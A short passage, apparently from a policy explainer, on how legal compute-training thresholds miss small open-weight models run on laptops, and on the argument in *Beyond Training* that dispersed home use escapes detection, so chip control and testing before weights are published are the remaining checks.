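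It still holds for the strongest models, such as Kimi K3, which are far too large for a home computer. Models that run on a laptop usually take too little training to reach either legal threshold, whatever their architecture, so a rule about large runs would not have covered them anyway.

*Beyond Training* says of dispersed use in general that many small installations could together use as much computing power as one frontier service, while each is too small to detect. Where checks on the software fail, it relies on controlling the chips instead. Home graphics cards are hard to control because millions of people already own them. For an open model small enough to run on these cards, the last practical time to test it and withhold it is before the developer publishes the weights.
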